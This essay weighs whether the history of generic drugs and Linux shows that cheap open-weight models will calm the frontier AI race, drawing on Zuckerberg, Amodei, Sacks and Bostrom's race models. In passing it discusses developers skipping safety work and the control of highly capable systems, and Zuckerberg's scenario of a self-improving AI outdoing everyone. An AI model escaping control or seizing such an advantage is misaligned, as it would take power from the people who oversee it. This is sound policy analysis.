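# Why software and generic-drug commoditization may mislead about frontier AI racing

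## How Linux, generic drugs and open-weight models became cheap substitutes

A product is commoditized when many suppliers offer near-identical versions of it, so that its price falls toward the cost of supplying it. For example, the British company Boots discovered the painkiller ibuprofen in the 1960s and sold it under a brand name. Many companies now make the same compound, and a supermarket's own tablets cost a few cents each. Server software changed similarly in the 1990s and 2000s, when Linux, a free operating system, replaced much of the commercial Unix that businesses had paid for.

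Something similar has been happening in artificial intelligence since about 2023. Several developers publish capable models that anyone can download for free, while others sell access to theirs. Some people conclude from the history of drugs and software that free models will make leadership in AI matter less, and that competition among the leading developers will cool. How well the comparison supports this view depends on how drugs and operating systems became cheap, which they did in quite different ways.

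An AI model consists mainly of weights, or parameters, which are numbers that training adjusts to determine how the model responds. There are often hundreds of billions of them. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) uses "open-weight" for models whose parameters anyone can download, modify and train further, such as R1, from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Customers can use a closed model, such as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, only through its developer or the developer's partners. An open-weight model is not necessarily open source, because the developer may keep the training data and code private. None of the sixteen notable open releases covered in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) came with the information about training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires.

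The frontier is the highest level of AI capability reached so far, and the public frontier is the highest level reached by a released model. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, declined to release its Mythos model publicly for fear that attackers would use it to exploit software flaws, so Mythos counted toward the frontier but not the public frontier. The lag is the time between a closed model reaching a level of capability and an open-weight model matching it. OpenAI released a preview of its reasoning model o1 in September 2024, and DeepSeek R1 appeared in January 2025. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, judges R1 broadly equal to o1 in mathematical and scientific reasoning, which implies a lag of about four months from the preview.

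Racing means spending more, or moving faster, than a developer would if rivals could not get ahead of it. For example, a laboratory is racing if it wants six months to test a model but releases it after two because a competitor is about to launch. The prize is the advantage in profit, research speed or power that the first developer gains over later ones. US drug law offers a small, well-defined prize of this sort. The first company to challenge a brand's patent with a generic copy can get 180 days on the market before the regulator approves any later challenger.

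### Generic drugs

Most pills contain a small molecule that a competent chemical company can work out how to make. The slow and costly part of developing a new drug is gathering evidence that it is safe and effective. The originator, the company that developed and first sold the drug, has to run several rounds of clinical trials to satisfy the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Before 1984, a company that wanted to sell a copy generally had to prove the same things again, because the law treated the originator's unpublished results as trade secrets, and often no company did. *How Increased Competition from Generic Drugs Has Affected Prices and Returns* (Cook, 1998), a study for the Congressional Budget Office, found that only 35 percent of top-selling drugs with expired patents had a generic version in 1983, excluding antibiotics and drugs approved before 1962.

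Since the Hatch-Waxman Act of 1984, a generic maker has been able to file an abbreviated application that relies on the originator's evidence of safety and efficacy, rather than repeating the studies. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Pharmaceutical Patent Disputes* (2025), the applicant only has to show that its product is pharmaceutically equivalent and bioequivalent to the approved drug. For pharmaceutical equivalence, the FDA's *What Makes a Generic the Same as a Brand-Name Drug?* lists the same active ingredient, dosage form, strength and route of administration. The inactive ingredients may differ if they are safe and do not change how the drug works.

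Two products are bioequivalent if patients absorb the active ingredient at the same rate and to the same extent from both. The usual test is small by the standards of drug research. For most products, the FDA's *Bioequivalence Studies With Pharmacokinetic Endpoints for Drugs Submitted Under an ANDA* (2026) recommends that healthy volunteers take a single dose of each product in random order, waiting long enough between doses for the first to clear. Researchers draw 12 to 18 blood samples per person per dose and plot the drug's concentration over time. The peak of the curve reflects the rate of absorption, and the area under the curve reflects the extent.

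For each measure, the applicant divides the generic's average by the originator's and calculates a 90 percent confidence interval around the ratio. In the standard analysis, the whole interval must lie between 80 and 125 percent. A generic that delivers 96 percent of the originator's exposure, with an interval from 90 to 102, passes, but one that delivers 84 percent, with an interval from 78 to 90, fails even though 84 is within the limits.

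Copying a drug is therefore cheap next to inventing one. Bringing a simple small-molecule generic to market costs about $2.4 million on average, according to a 2022 US health department study cited by Healthcare Brew, a trade news outlet. Sertkaya, Beleche and colleagues (2024), in *Costs of Drug Development and Research and Development Intensity in the US*, put the mean cost of a new drug at $879 million, including failures and the cost of capital. Complicated products such as eye drops and injectables cost more to copy than a plain tablet. Sertkaya, Lord and Berger (2021), in *Cost of Generic Drug Development and Approval*, found that the bioequivalence studies in people that replaced full clinical trials make up a major portion of what a generic maker spends on development.

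The originator first sells the drug for many years without this competition. A US patent usually lasts 20 years from filing, and Hatch-Waxman lengthened the term for some drugs to make up for FDA review time. But companies file early, so several years of the patent pass before the drug goes on sale. *Market Exclusivity Length for Drugs with New Generic or Biosimilar Competition, 2012-2018* (2020) covers 264 small-molecule drugs that met their first generic competitor in those years. New drugs had a median of 14.4 years of protected sales, and modified versions of existing products had 9.9. The median for biologics, which come from living organisms and have a separate approval route for copies, was 21.5 years, though the sample contained only four.

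A generic maker can try to shorten the wait by certifying to the FDA that a patent is invalid or that its product does not infringe it. If the patent holder sues within 45 days, the FDA generally cannot approve the copy for 30 months while they litigate. If the court upholds the patent and finds infringement, the copy generally has to wait until the patent expires. Cook found that, for top-selling drugs, the Act cut the average delay between patent expiry and the first generic from more than three years to less than three months.

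How far the price of a drug falls depends heavily on how many companies make a generic version. In *Generic Competition and Drug Prices* (2019), the FDA economists Conrad and Lutter studied 181 drug products whose first generics appeared between 2015 and 2017. They compared the prices manufacturers received for the generics with the brand's price in the three months before generic entry. The median generic price was 39 percent lower with one generic maker, 54 percent lower with two, 79 percent lower with four, and over 95 percent lower with six or more.

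These are wholesale figures for drugs sold through retail pharmacies, and they leave out some rebates, so patients' savings may differ. They also don't prove that each extra maker caused the next price drop, since large markets attract more makers. In 61 percent of the monthly observations, a product had only one or two generic makers, so the typical discount in the sample was closer to 50 percent than 90 percent.

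Generics nevertheless came to dominate the volume of US prescribing. They made up 19 percent of prescription drugs sold in 1984, counted in tablets, capsules and similar units, and 43 percent in 1996. The Act was only part of the reason. By 1980 most states had allowed pharmacists to dispense a generic when a doctor prescribed a brand-name drug, and insurers later pushed patients toward generics too. AAM's *2026 U.S. Generic & Biosimilar Medicines Savings Report* (2026), from the generic makers' trade association, puts generics at 89 percent of prescriptions filled in 2025 but 11.6 percent of the roughly $910 billion spent on prescription drugs. The other $804 billion went to brand-name drugs. Old drugs became cheap, but most of the money still goes to drugs that nobody may copy yet or that few companies have copied.

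### Linux

Ken Thompson, Dennis Ritchie and their colleagues at Bell Labs, AT&T's research arm, began writing Unix in 1969. By the late 1980s Sun Microsystems, Hewlett-Packard, IBM and others were selling their own versions, usually with their machines. The versions differed in detail but shared a design. In 1988 the engineering association IEEE published POSIX, a standard that set out much of what a Unix-like system must do for the programs that run on it.

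A stable, public design gave programmers a fixed target. The kernel, the core of an operating system, manages programs' access to hardware. When a program needs a file, it sends the kernel a request in a set form, and the kernel gets the file from the disk. Programmers can write a new kernel without seeing the old one's code, as long as the new one handles the same requests in the same way. Software written for the old system then needs recompiling and perhaps some adjustment, but not a full rewrite.

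Linus Torvalds, a student at the University of Helsinki, started writing Linux, a Unix-like kernel for ordinary personal computers with Intel processors, in 1991. Much of the rest of a working system already existed, because Richard Stallman's GNU project had spent years rewriting the standard Unix tools as free software. In 1992 Torvalds placed Linux under GNU's General Public License, which lets anyone copy, change and sell the software but requires whoever distributes a changed version to supply its source code on the same terms. A company could therefore build a business on Linux, but it could not sell an improved version while keeping its source code secret.

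Volunteers wrote most of the early Linux code and exchanged corrections over the internet. Companies took on more of the work as they came to rely on Linux. Red Hat sold support and tested versions to businesses from the mid-1990s. IBM announced in 2000 that it would spend $1 billion on Linux the following year. Intel, Google and many others assigned their own engineers to the kernel, and by the 2010s paid employees were writing the large majority of changes. Companies such as IBM and Intel had a commercial reason to contribute, because IBM's servers and consulting and Intel's chips are complements of an operating system, meaning that they are worth more to customers when the operating system is cheap.

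Linux had strong advantages on servers. Commercial Unix tended to come with expensive hardware from the same vendor, while Linux ran on inexpensive PC-style machines that many firms made. Administrators already knew the commands, and the important server programs, such as web servers and databases, already ran on Linux or were fairly easy to port. Taboga describes the typical early users of open-source software as firms with strong in-house engineering, or with so many machines that per-machine license fees added up. Internet companies fit both descriptions. Oracle bought Sun, once the best-known Unix vendor, in 2010, and since November 2017 every machine on the TOP500 list of the world's fastest supercomputers has run Linux.

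By contrast, Linux has stayed at a few percent of desktop computers. It reproduced the Unix interface, but the programs that office workers and households wanted used the Windows interface, which Microsoft controlled and kept extending. Microsoft Office and most games did not run on Linux, or ran only through translation software that was often unreliable. PC makers preinstalled Windows and included its price in the price of the machine, so buyers who chose Linux saved little or nothing and then had to install it and find printer drivers. Taboga notes that users without special technical needs were often buying a complete system with documentation, training and support. The Linux kernel later reached ordinary consumers in enormous numbers through Google's Android phones, a market where Windows was not similarly dominant.

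Copyright law allowed all this because it protects a program's text but lets others write a different program that does the same job. In 2003 the software company SCO sued IBM, alleging that IBM had put Unix code into Linux. The case unsettled some business users for years, but in 2010 a jury found that SCO did not own the Unix copyrights, and Linux remained free to use.

### Open-weight models

Developers published weights long before anyone sold access to a language model. *How to Think About Open Weight Models*, by the software-industry analyst firm RedMonk, traces the practice to AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, and to OpenAI's GPT-1 in 2018. OpenAI withheld GPT-2 for nine months and kept GPT-3 closed in 2020. The current line of open-weight models began with Meta, which gave researchers the weights of its Llama model in February 2023 and let most businesses use Llama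 2 that July. DeepSeek published R1 on January 20, 2025. The Chinese companies Alibaba, Moonshot AI, Z.ai and MiniMax followed with strong open releases, and OpenAI released open weights again that year with gpt-oss. Meta, however, launched a closed model, Muse Spark, in 2026. On July 16, 2026, Moonshot announced Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, and promised to release the weights later. It ranked third on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a composite of capability tests, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. By Mozilla's count, closed models held the top four places on that index by September 1 and open models held the next four, including one whose developer had promised the weights but not yet released them.

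Even when a model's weights are free, somebody has to pay for the computers that run it. But the developer can't set the price alone, because any company with suitable hardware can offer the model. Competition therefore tied R1's price to the cost of renting chips. DeepSeek itself charged $2.19 per million tokens of output (a token is a word or a piece of one), when OpenAI charged $60 for o1-preview. Kimi K3 was less of a bargain at $15, which was half the price of GPT-5.6 Sol but more than three times that of some slightly weaker models. It is also too large for most users to run on their own equipment.

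A generic maker reproduces a particular molecule, but Moonshot and DeepSeek could not see the weights of any closed model, so they had to train new models to reach similar results. Training the base model underlying R1 cost a reported $5.6 million, excluding earlier research and experiments. A developer may also use distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. Exact copying is possible only after a developer publishes a model's weights, when anyone can duplicate them for the price of a download.

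The legal status of open-weight models is less settled than that of generic drugs or Linux. Each developer attaches its own license, and Moonshot chose more restrictive terms for K3 than for its predecessor, K2. RedMonk points out that the law has not yet established whether copyright covers weights. If it does not, that would undermine licenses that depend on copyright. Because of this uncertainty, developers who object to distillation generally accuse the other party of breaking their terms of service rather than infringing copyright.

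| | Generic drugs | Linux | Open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What the copier reproduces** | The originator's active ingredient, strength and dosage form | The behavior of Unix, in newly written code | A closed model's level of capability, in newly trained weights; after release, the published weights themselves |
| **Wait before copying** | Median of 14.4 years of protected sales for new small-molecule drugs | No fixed legal term; Torvalds began 22 years after Unix | No fixed legal term; in practice months, about four by Mozilla's estimate |
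| **Cost of a copy** | About $2.4 million to bring a simple generic to market, then manufacturing | Years of programming by volunteers and company employees; almost nothing for each further copy | A new training run, at millions of dollars or more; almost nothing to download the result, but costly hardware to run the largest models |
| **Legal footing** | The Hatch-Waxman Act, once patents expire or a challenge to them succeeds | Copyright protects code and not function; the General Public License governs reuse | The developer's license, with copyright in weights unsettled; terms of service restrict distillation of closed models |

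## Three views of what cheap open models do to the race

The argument that free models will calm the AI race has four steps:

1. Once an open-weight model matches a closed one, the price of that level of capability falls toward the cost of running it.
2. Leading therefore earns less profit.
3. Developers therefore race less.
4. No single developer ends up with everything.

Suppose a developer charges $30 per million tokens for a closed model that costs $5 to run. A competitor then releases an equally good open-weight model, and hosting companies rent chips and sell access to it for $6. The closed developer has to come close to that price or lose its customers, so its margin drops from $25 to about $1. The developer had planned to spend billions on a successor. It can no longer expect $25 margins to pay for that work, so it spends less and takes longer. Anyone with the hardware can run the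 open model, so nobody can shut everyone else out.

Most people who welcome open models say that prices will fall, that no one company will end up in control, or both. Few also claim that developers will slow down. The clearest support for that claim is theoretical. In the model in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), if all developers publish their findings at once, they slow to the pace they would choose jointly. Even if no one company ends up in control, developers may not slow down, because several of them could keep overtaking each other at full speed.

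### The view that the precedents carry over

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, compared open AI models to Linux in *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, a letter that accompanied the Llama 3.1 models in July 2024. He wrote that Linux overtook the closed versions of Unix because it was cheaper, because programmers could modify it, and eventually because it was better. He expected open models to become the industry's standard platform in the same way. He doubted that any developer could keep a lasting advantage in models, and noted that giving Llama away did not undercut Meta's revenue as it would for a company that sells access. Because Meta earned its money from advertising, cheap models put pressure on its rivals at little cost to Meta.

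Zuckerberg was thus predicting lower prices and profits for closed developers, but not a slower race. He expected Llama to become the industry's most advanced model the following year, which it did not. Meta then set up a new research group and, according to The Star's *Five takeaways from Zuckerberg's 6,500-word manifesto on AI* (2026), prioritized models it could keep closed and charge for.

Zuckerberg defended open models again on August 10, 2026, in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*. Meta's recent models had fallen short of OpenAI's and Anthropic's, and Nolan (2026), in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*, suggests that the company hoped openness would set it apart. Price is only a small part of the essay's argument. Zuckerberg mainly argues that wide access to superintelligence, meaning AI beyond human ability, stops any one party from dominating. His example is a superintelligent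 lawyer. A single person with such a lawyer could win cases they deserved to lose, he says, but courts would be fairer than they are today if everyone had one. He reasons the same way about businesses and computer security.

Zuckerberg still expects a very fast race. He writes that developers copy each other's innovations within months, but that customers always want the best model, so even a two-month lead is "incredibly valuable". He therefore warns against any rule that delays American releases, even by a month. He sees quick copying as a reason to hurry, while in the calming argument it makes a lead less valuable and so gives developers a reason to relax.

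He also describes a case in which wide access might not be enough to spread power. An AI system that improved its own efficiency might get a hundred times as much intelligence from each gigawatt of electricity. It could then outdo everyone else combined while using a fraction of the world's computers. His remedy would intensify the race. He wants several developers to reach that point at about the same time, and he wants Meta and others to build enough computing capacity to keep up while reserving most of it for ordinary users.

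Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter of July 24 that now has more than 200 signatories, also starts from open-source software. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) traces the letter to the debut of Kimi K3, when the US government was considering action against open models. Many signatories would gain from cheap models. Nvidia and AMD sell the chips that run them, Amazon and Microsoft rent out the computers, and many smaller companies build products on them. Google and OpenAI, which sell closed models, signed a little later.

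The signatories argue that open weights lower costs and stop AI's gains from concentrating in a few hands. But they still expect demand for frontier models, since they want organizations to use efficient, specialized models for most work and reserve the most capable ones for problems that need them. They also praise competition because it "spurs innovation", so if they are right, open weights should speed up development.

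David Sacks, a technology investor and then the White House's AI adviser, made a similar case in an August 2025 post, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct*. He wrote that the top models scored similarly on benchmarks and their developers kept overtaking each other, contrary to predictions that the leading model would improve itself and leave the others far behind. He also wrote that open models offered 80 to 90 percent of the capability at 10 to 20 percent of the cost. He concluded that AI had so far avoided monopoly, though he allowed that the market might still consolidate once the investment boom ended.

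Similar scores are good evidence that no developer had pulled far ahead by mid-2025, but they aren't evidence that the race was calm, since developers who all move equally fast also stay level. Sacks welcomed the vigorous competition among five American companies because he thought it brought out the best in them and would help the United States win.

Ramez Naam, a science-fiction author and clean-energy investor, comes closer to saying that leading is not worthwhile. In *Common AI Narratives are Wrong (Video and Part 1)*, he counts 14 changes at the top of the benchmark rankings in 12 months, among four companies, and estimates that open models are perhaps three months behind. He argues that no company has shown it can turn a lead into faster progress. He expects most of the value to go to users, and cites an estimate by the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues that in mid-2025 consumers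 got about $14 of value for every dollar of AI companies' revenue.

That ratio describes how users and developers divide the gains, and a small share of a very large total can still be worth racing for. Naam expects developers to earn enormous revenues and spend hundreds of billions of dollars on better models. His evidence supports the claim that capability will be cheap and power dispersed much better than it supports the claim that developers will show restraint.

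The comparison with generic drugs comes from Martin Alderson, who writes about AI as a paying customer. In *Open weights are quietly closing up*, he notes that hosting companies generally charge less than a tenth of the frontier price per token for open models. This puts pressure on closed developers even when their customers stay. He argues that if closed developers all raised prices fivefold overnight, a huge number of customers would switch, especially for less demanding work. He compares this to how pharmaceutical companies respond to generics, by concentrating on new treatments a step ahead of those others can copy.

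He also worries that developers may stop releasing free models. Alibaba has released some models first, or only, through its paid service, and the license for Kimi K2.6 requires large commercial users to display the model's name. If the best developers stopped publishing weights, a few companies could charge far more. Alderson says he would pay ten times today's prices without hesitation.

Alderson's comparison shows a gap in the calming argument, because staying a step ahead is still racing. A developer deciding whether to build a new model compares what it would earn with and without it. Suppose the developer whose margin was $25 would earn $30 with its next model. The new model adds $5 to the margin if there is no free rival, but $29 if there is one, because the developer would then earn only $1 without the new model.

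But the extra margin lasts only until an open model catches up. If that takes four months, an extra $29 a month comes to $116, compared with $120 for an extra $5 a month over two years, assuming the same sales throughout. On these invented numbers the two effects almost cancel, and a five-month lag would give the developer more reason to build the new model than it had before. Free models can therefore make last year's product nearly worthless without reducing developers' incentive to build the next one.

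### The view that the precedents mislead

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks it is a mistake to apply the history of open-source software to AI. His company sells closed models that free ones could undercut, and critics including Sacks have accused it of using safety concerns to protect that business. In a July 2025 interview, transcribed by The Singju Post, the journalist Alex Kantrowitz asked him what would happen if open models became good enough to replace Anthropic's. Amodei replied that business leaders were using terms, such as "commoditization", from the last generation of technology.

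Amodei argued that many people's improvements to an open model don't add up as they do in software, because nobody can read a model's weights the way programmers read the source code of Linux and add to each other's work. He also said that open models aren't free to run and that customers care about how good a model is. When DeepSeek released a model, he said, he asked whether it was better than Anthropic's at the tasks that mattered. He did not care whether it was open, and called the whole issue a "red herring". Nvidia replied that lobbying against open source would stifle innovation and make AI less safe, according to *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei escalates war of words with Jensen Huang* (Lichtenberg, 2025).

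The point about running costs does little to weaken the argument that cheap open models calm the race, which requires only that the price fall toward those costs, as R1's did.

Amodei's forecast about prices is a better objection. He expected any given level of intelligence to become cheaper, but the price of the best model to stay about the same, because each new model can do more valuable work. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO talks about being labeled a doomer and his OpenAI departure* recounts an example from the same interview, in which a model advances from undergraduate to graduate level in biochemistry. Most consumers would hardly notice, but a pharmaceutical company such as Pfizer might find the model ten times as valuable. If he is right, an open model that reaches undergraduate level would lower prices at that level, as the calming argument predicts, and destroy the profit there. The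 graduate-level model would remain as lucrative as before, so companies would still be rewarded for leading.

Llama 3.1, the release that prompted Zuckerberg's comparison, was much less open than Linux. Meta published the weights, some utilities and a technical report, but not the training data or the training software. The license excluded companies that already had more than 700 million monthly users unless Meta gave them separate permission. Anyone who released an improved version had to begin its name with "Llama". Training the models took 39.3 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips, or about 4,500 years on a single chip, so very few organizations could have repeated the work even with the data and code.

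Llama users depended on Meta in a way that Linux users do not depend on any one sponsor. If IBM stopped paying for work on Linux, the other contributors would carry on from the same source code. When Meta turned to closed models, outsiders could keep using and adapting the old Llama weights, but they did not have the data, software or computing power to train the successor that Meta would have built.

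In July 2026, after Anthropic declined to sign the open letter, Amodei explained his position in a statement on Anthropic's website. He called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good, and agreed with the signatories that open weights widen access and strengthen competition, at least for some uses. He opposed banning Chinese open models, and acknowledged that a ban would shield American developers from competition. He wanted tighter chip controls and a crackdown on large-scale distillation, which he thinks can bring Chinese developers to within a few months of the American frontier.

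His greatest fear is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful AI than the United States and use it to gain permanent military superiority. He argues that publishing model weights is irrelevant to this danger. The most dangerous model might be one that a state trains in secret for its army. Cheaper commercial AI doesn't make military superiority less valuable, so a government that fears defeat has little reason to slow down when chatbots become less profitable.

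The precedents might mislead for several reasons. Ibuprofen and the Unix interface changed little while others copied them, but AI developers keep replacing their best models with better ones. Originators of new drugs typically had more than a decade of protected sales, while a closed model may have only months before an open one matches it. Thousands of people could each write a small part of Linux, but somebody has to fund a large training run for each generation of AI models. An AI developer can train on the answers of a rival's new model, whereas a generic maker usually waits for patents to expire. The first company to sell a painkiller gained revenue, but the first to develop a much stronger AI might also gain faster research or military power.

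Some of these differences favor the argument that cheap open models will calm the race. Short leads and easy copying should make leading less profitable than it was for drug companies. But the improving product and the larger prize give developers reasons to keep racing.

### The view that open release speeds the race

The concern that openness could make a race more dangerous predates today's open-weight models. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at the University of Oxford who had no model to sell, analyzed it in 2017 in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*. The paper mainly discusses releasing source code promptly and publishing algorithms and scientific ideas freely. If everybody has the same algorithms, developers differ mostly in their data and computing power, so more of them can stay close to the frontier and the leader has a smaller lead.

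A lead gives a careful developer time for safety work. Suppose it finishes a very capable system and needs six months to build and test a way of controlling it. With a year's lead it can do this and still finish first, but with a month's lead it must either skip the work or let a less careful developer overtake it. The same problem arises if a safety measure makes the system slower or less capable. Bostrom's example is a safe AI that runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one, which only a developer with a comfortable lead could accept. Having more developers in the race also makes it harder for them all to agree on caution, and more likely that at least one will go ahead without it.

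Open-weight releases should tighten the race less than the openness Bostrom had in mind, because the recipients get a finished model without the method for making it. The best open models also tend to come from developers who are behind, so when Moonshot publishes weights, it helps other followers more than it helps anyone overtake Anthropic or OpenAI. But a follower that can study and adapt a strong model for free has less work to do, so more developers may stay close to the leaders.

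Bostrom also considered whether openness could slow progress. If the law or social norms pushed all developers to be open, they would find it harder to profit from new ideas and might invest less in research, as in the calming argument. They would still have some reasons to invest. Copying takes time, so an inventor keeps a short head start, and it may own a complement that becomes more valuable. Companies also do research to keep up with the state of the art. Openness would also reduce duplicated research. Bostrom judged the overall effect of such a rule ambiguous. But his best guess was that progress speeds up when a single developer chooses to be more open, as today's publishers of weights do.

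He agreed with Zuckerberg and Sacks that openness makes it less likely that a small group will monopolize the benefits of AI. But he doubted that having many AI systems would keep people safe. Open development encourages developers to build on the same code, and systems that share a template may share the same flaw. Equal access to algorithms also makes computing power more important, so influence over AI would tend to follow existing wealth.

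*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) had earlier presented a small mathematical model of such a race. Each of *n* teams has a random capability *c* between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* finishes first, so choosing more safety slows a team down. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*. The paper calls *e* enmity, but *e* also represents the size of the prize, since it measures how much better it is to win than to lose.

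Suppose the teams know one another's capabilities and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by Δ. To overtake a leader with safety level *s*, the runner-up has to cut its own safety to just below *s* − Δ. Winning this way is worth about *s* − Δ to the runner-up, because that is the chance its AI works. Letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The runner-up holds back as long as *s*(1 − *e*) is at least *s* − Δ, which simplifies to *s* ≤ Δ/*e*. The leader therefore sets its safety level at Δ/*e*, or at 1 if Δ/*e* is larger than 1.

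With a lead of 0.4 and a prize of 0.5, the safety level is 0.8 and the risk of disaster is 20 percent. If open release halves the lead to 0.2, the safety level falls to 0.4 and the risk rises to 60 percent. But if cheap models also halve the prize to 0.25, the safety level returns to 0.8. Open release therefore makes this race safer only if it shrinks the prize by a larger proportion than the lead. Much of the disagreement between the calming argument and Bostrom's is about whether the prize or the lead shrinks more.

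More teams usually make the outcome worse. If no team knows anybody's capability, including its own, each sets its safety level at μ/(*en*), up to a maximum of 1. When μ and *e* are both 1, the risk of disaster is 50 percent with two teams and 80 percent with five. If everyone knows everyone's capability, the risk rises to 67 percent with two teams and 83 percent with five, because a leader who sees a rival close behind takes fewer precautions. Open release can add teams near the frontier, and it lets rivals measure exactly how good the published model is. Both effects are reasons for concern under the race model.

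The model has one contest and one decisive winner, which suits a race to build a transformative AI better than yearly product launches. It also leaves out research budgets, so it can show when developers would cut corners, but not whether lower profits would lead them to spend less.

An experiment with human players gives some support to the idea that a lead encourages caution. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development without knowing how long the game would last. They chose the unsafe option more often when they were behind or when their opponent had just chosen it, and less often when they were ahead. These findings come from exploratory analyses of a stylized game, so they are suggestive at best. They suggest that open release could make a trailing developer more cautious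 by helping it catch up, but make the leader less cautious by shrinking its lead.

Openness can also reduce the hostility that makes a race dangerous. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that sharing technology builds trust and so lowers *e*. Bostrom argues that developers who expect to share fully in the benefits of AI, even if a rival gets there first, have less reason to put speed before safety. This is probably the best argument that open release can calm a race, and it does not depend on falling prices. But rivals must believe that a developer will keep sharing, and Bostrom points out that a developer who can stop at any time has made no such commitment. Meta, for example, switched from open to closed models, then announced in August 2026 that it planned to open Muse Spark 1.2. A competitor could hardly slow down on the assumption that Meta would share what it built next.

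## Whether the product stands still or keeps improving

Every brand of ibuprofen contains the same compound, so a customer who buys the cheapest one gives up nothing. But a free AI model that matches last year's best closed model may be much worse than this year's. This difference is one reason the precedents may mislead, but it is easy to overstate.

Programmers have kept improving Linux for 35 years. For the first decade or so, they mostly knew what to build because commercial Unix already had it. For example, IBM added a journaling file system to its version of Unix in 1990. This keeps a log of changes to the disk, so that a crash is less likely to damage files. By about 2002, Linux had several such systems, including one that IBM contributed. Unix vendors could still add features after that, but Linux already did what most server customers needed, and few of them would pay much for more.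 A product that keeps improving can therefore become a commodity once the improvements matter little to buyers.

A drug's molecule never changes, but drug companies keep introducing new drugs. The price of ibuprofen collapsed, and the industry went on to develop statins, cancer drugs and weight-loss injections.

### Matching models to drugs

The implications of the generic-drug analogy depend on whether a drug corresponds to AI as a whole or to a single model. If it corresponds to AI as a whole, the companies that developed AI will lose most of their business to open-weight models, which are the generics. But if each model corresponds to a drug, GPT-4 is like ibuprofen and the next model is like the next new medicine. Developers then lose the income from each model in turn and survive by making another, as companies that develop new drugs have done since the Hatch-Waxman Act.

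Prices so far fit the model-by-model comparison better. Dubach, in *AI Models Are the New Rebar*, reports that GPT-4's level of performance on difficult science questions cost $30 per million input tokens in early 2023 and less than $0.10 with open models three years later. Customers still pay far more than that for the best closed models.

In the drug industry, cheap copies can even push the original makers to bring out new products faster. American Action Forum's *The Patent Cliff and the Drug Market's Innovation Cycle* describes how a company that loses protection on several major drugs at about the same time has to replace the revenue quickly enough to keep paying for research, late-stage trials and factories. A company may also hold back an improved drug to protect sales of its existing one, as *Competition and New Product Introductions* (2024) points out. Generics largely remove that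 reason to delay by taking those sales first.

The comparison is imperfect because a new AI model does nearly everything the old one did, whereas a new cancer drug can't replace a painkiller. A free older model can therefore replace the new one whenever the customer's work is easy enough. In this respect a new AI model is more like a new painkiller, which has to be noticeably better than ibuprofen before anyone will pay extra for it. The most relevant evidence is therefore what originators do once a particular area of medicine has many generics.

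### What generic competition did to originators' research

Branstetter, Chatterjee and Higgins (2014) tried to measure this in *Starving (or Fattening) the Golden Goose?*, which they revised in 2022 as *Generic Competition and the Incentives for Early-Stage Pharmaceutical Innovation*. The paper covers 1998 to 2010, when generics' share of US prescriptions rose quickly, from 53 percent in 2002 to 72 percent in 2008.

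They used a classification that divides medicine into 126 treatment areas, such as diuretics and beta blockers. For each company, area and year, they counted the new compounds entering laboratory development or the first phase of human trials. They compared this count with the company's exposure to generics in the previous year, which was generics' share of the combined sales of generics and the company's own brand-name drugs in that area. If patients took 60 million doses of generics and 40 million doses of the company's brands, its exposure was 60 percent.

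In the main estimate, a company whose exposure was 10 percent higher, say 66 percent instead of 60, started 6.7 percent fewer new compounds in that area. It also started 6 percent fewer compounds that would be the first of their kind, so companies were not just dropping minor variations on old drugs.

A company whose research was failing could show the same pattern even if generics had no effect, because it would start few projects while generics gradually replaced its aging drugs. Branstetter and colleagues therefore controlled for each company's past successes and failures, and for the amount of recent science relevant to each area. They also made estimates using generic makers' legal challenges to patents, which bring in generics for reasons largely unrelated to the originator's current research. Those estimates were larger, at 12.5 and 13.9 percent, while some other methods gave only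 3 or 4 percent. The size of the effect is quite uncertain, but its direction was consistent.

Two further checks make a causal effect more plausible. Generic competition had no significant effect on drugs already in late trials, which companies are reluctant to abandon after spending so much on them. It also had no significant effect in epilepsy, depression and psychosis, where doctors hesitate to switch a patient who is doing well to a cheaper drug.

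Within a single treatment area, these results support the calming argument, because originators did less research after cheap copies arrived. But the total number of new compounds in early development rose over the period. Companies moved their effort to areas with fewer generics and, within areas, shifted toward biologics, which generic makers had no practical way to copy in the US at the time. Companies with weak research records in an area accounted for nearly all of the decline there, and the most productive ones hardly cut back. The rising total shows that research effort can grow while copying is widespread, but it doesn't prove that generics increased research overall, since science and demand were changing too.

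A study of a different kind of setback points more clearly toward extra spending. *Find and Replace* (Krieger, Li and Thakor, 2021) examines companies after the FDA issued a public safety warning about one of their drugs, and the warning reduced their revenue. Compared with drug companies without a warning, they increased research spending by 21 percent relative to their assets. Most of the increase went on buying drugs that other companies were already developing. The usual chance of such a purchase was 11 percent, and it rose by 8 percentage points after a warning. The companies did not start more projects of their own than before.

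The buyers tended to have few promising drugs in development, and they looked for replacements in the same treatment area. Krieger and colleagues attribute this to sales teams, factories and relationships with doctors that would otherwise have gone unused. Rivals that were developing drugs for the area but had none on sale there tended to leave it.

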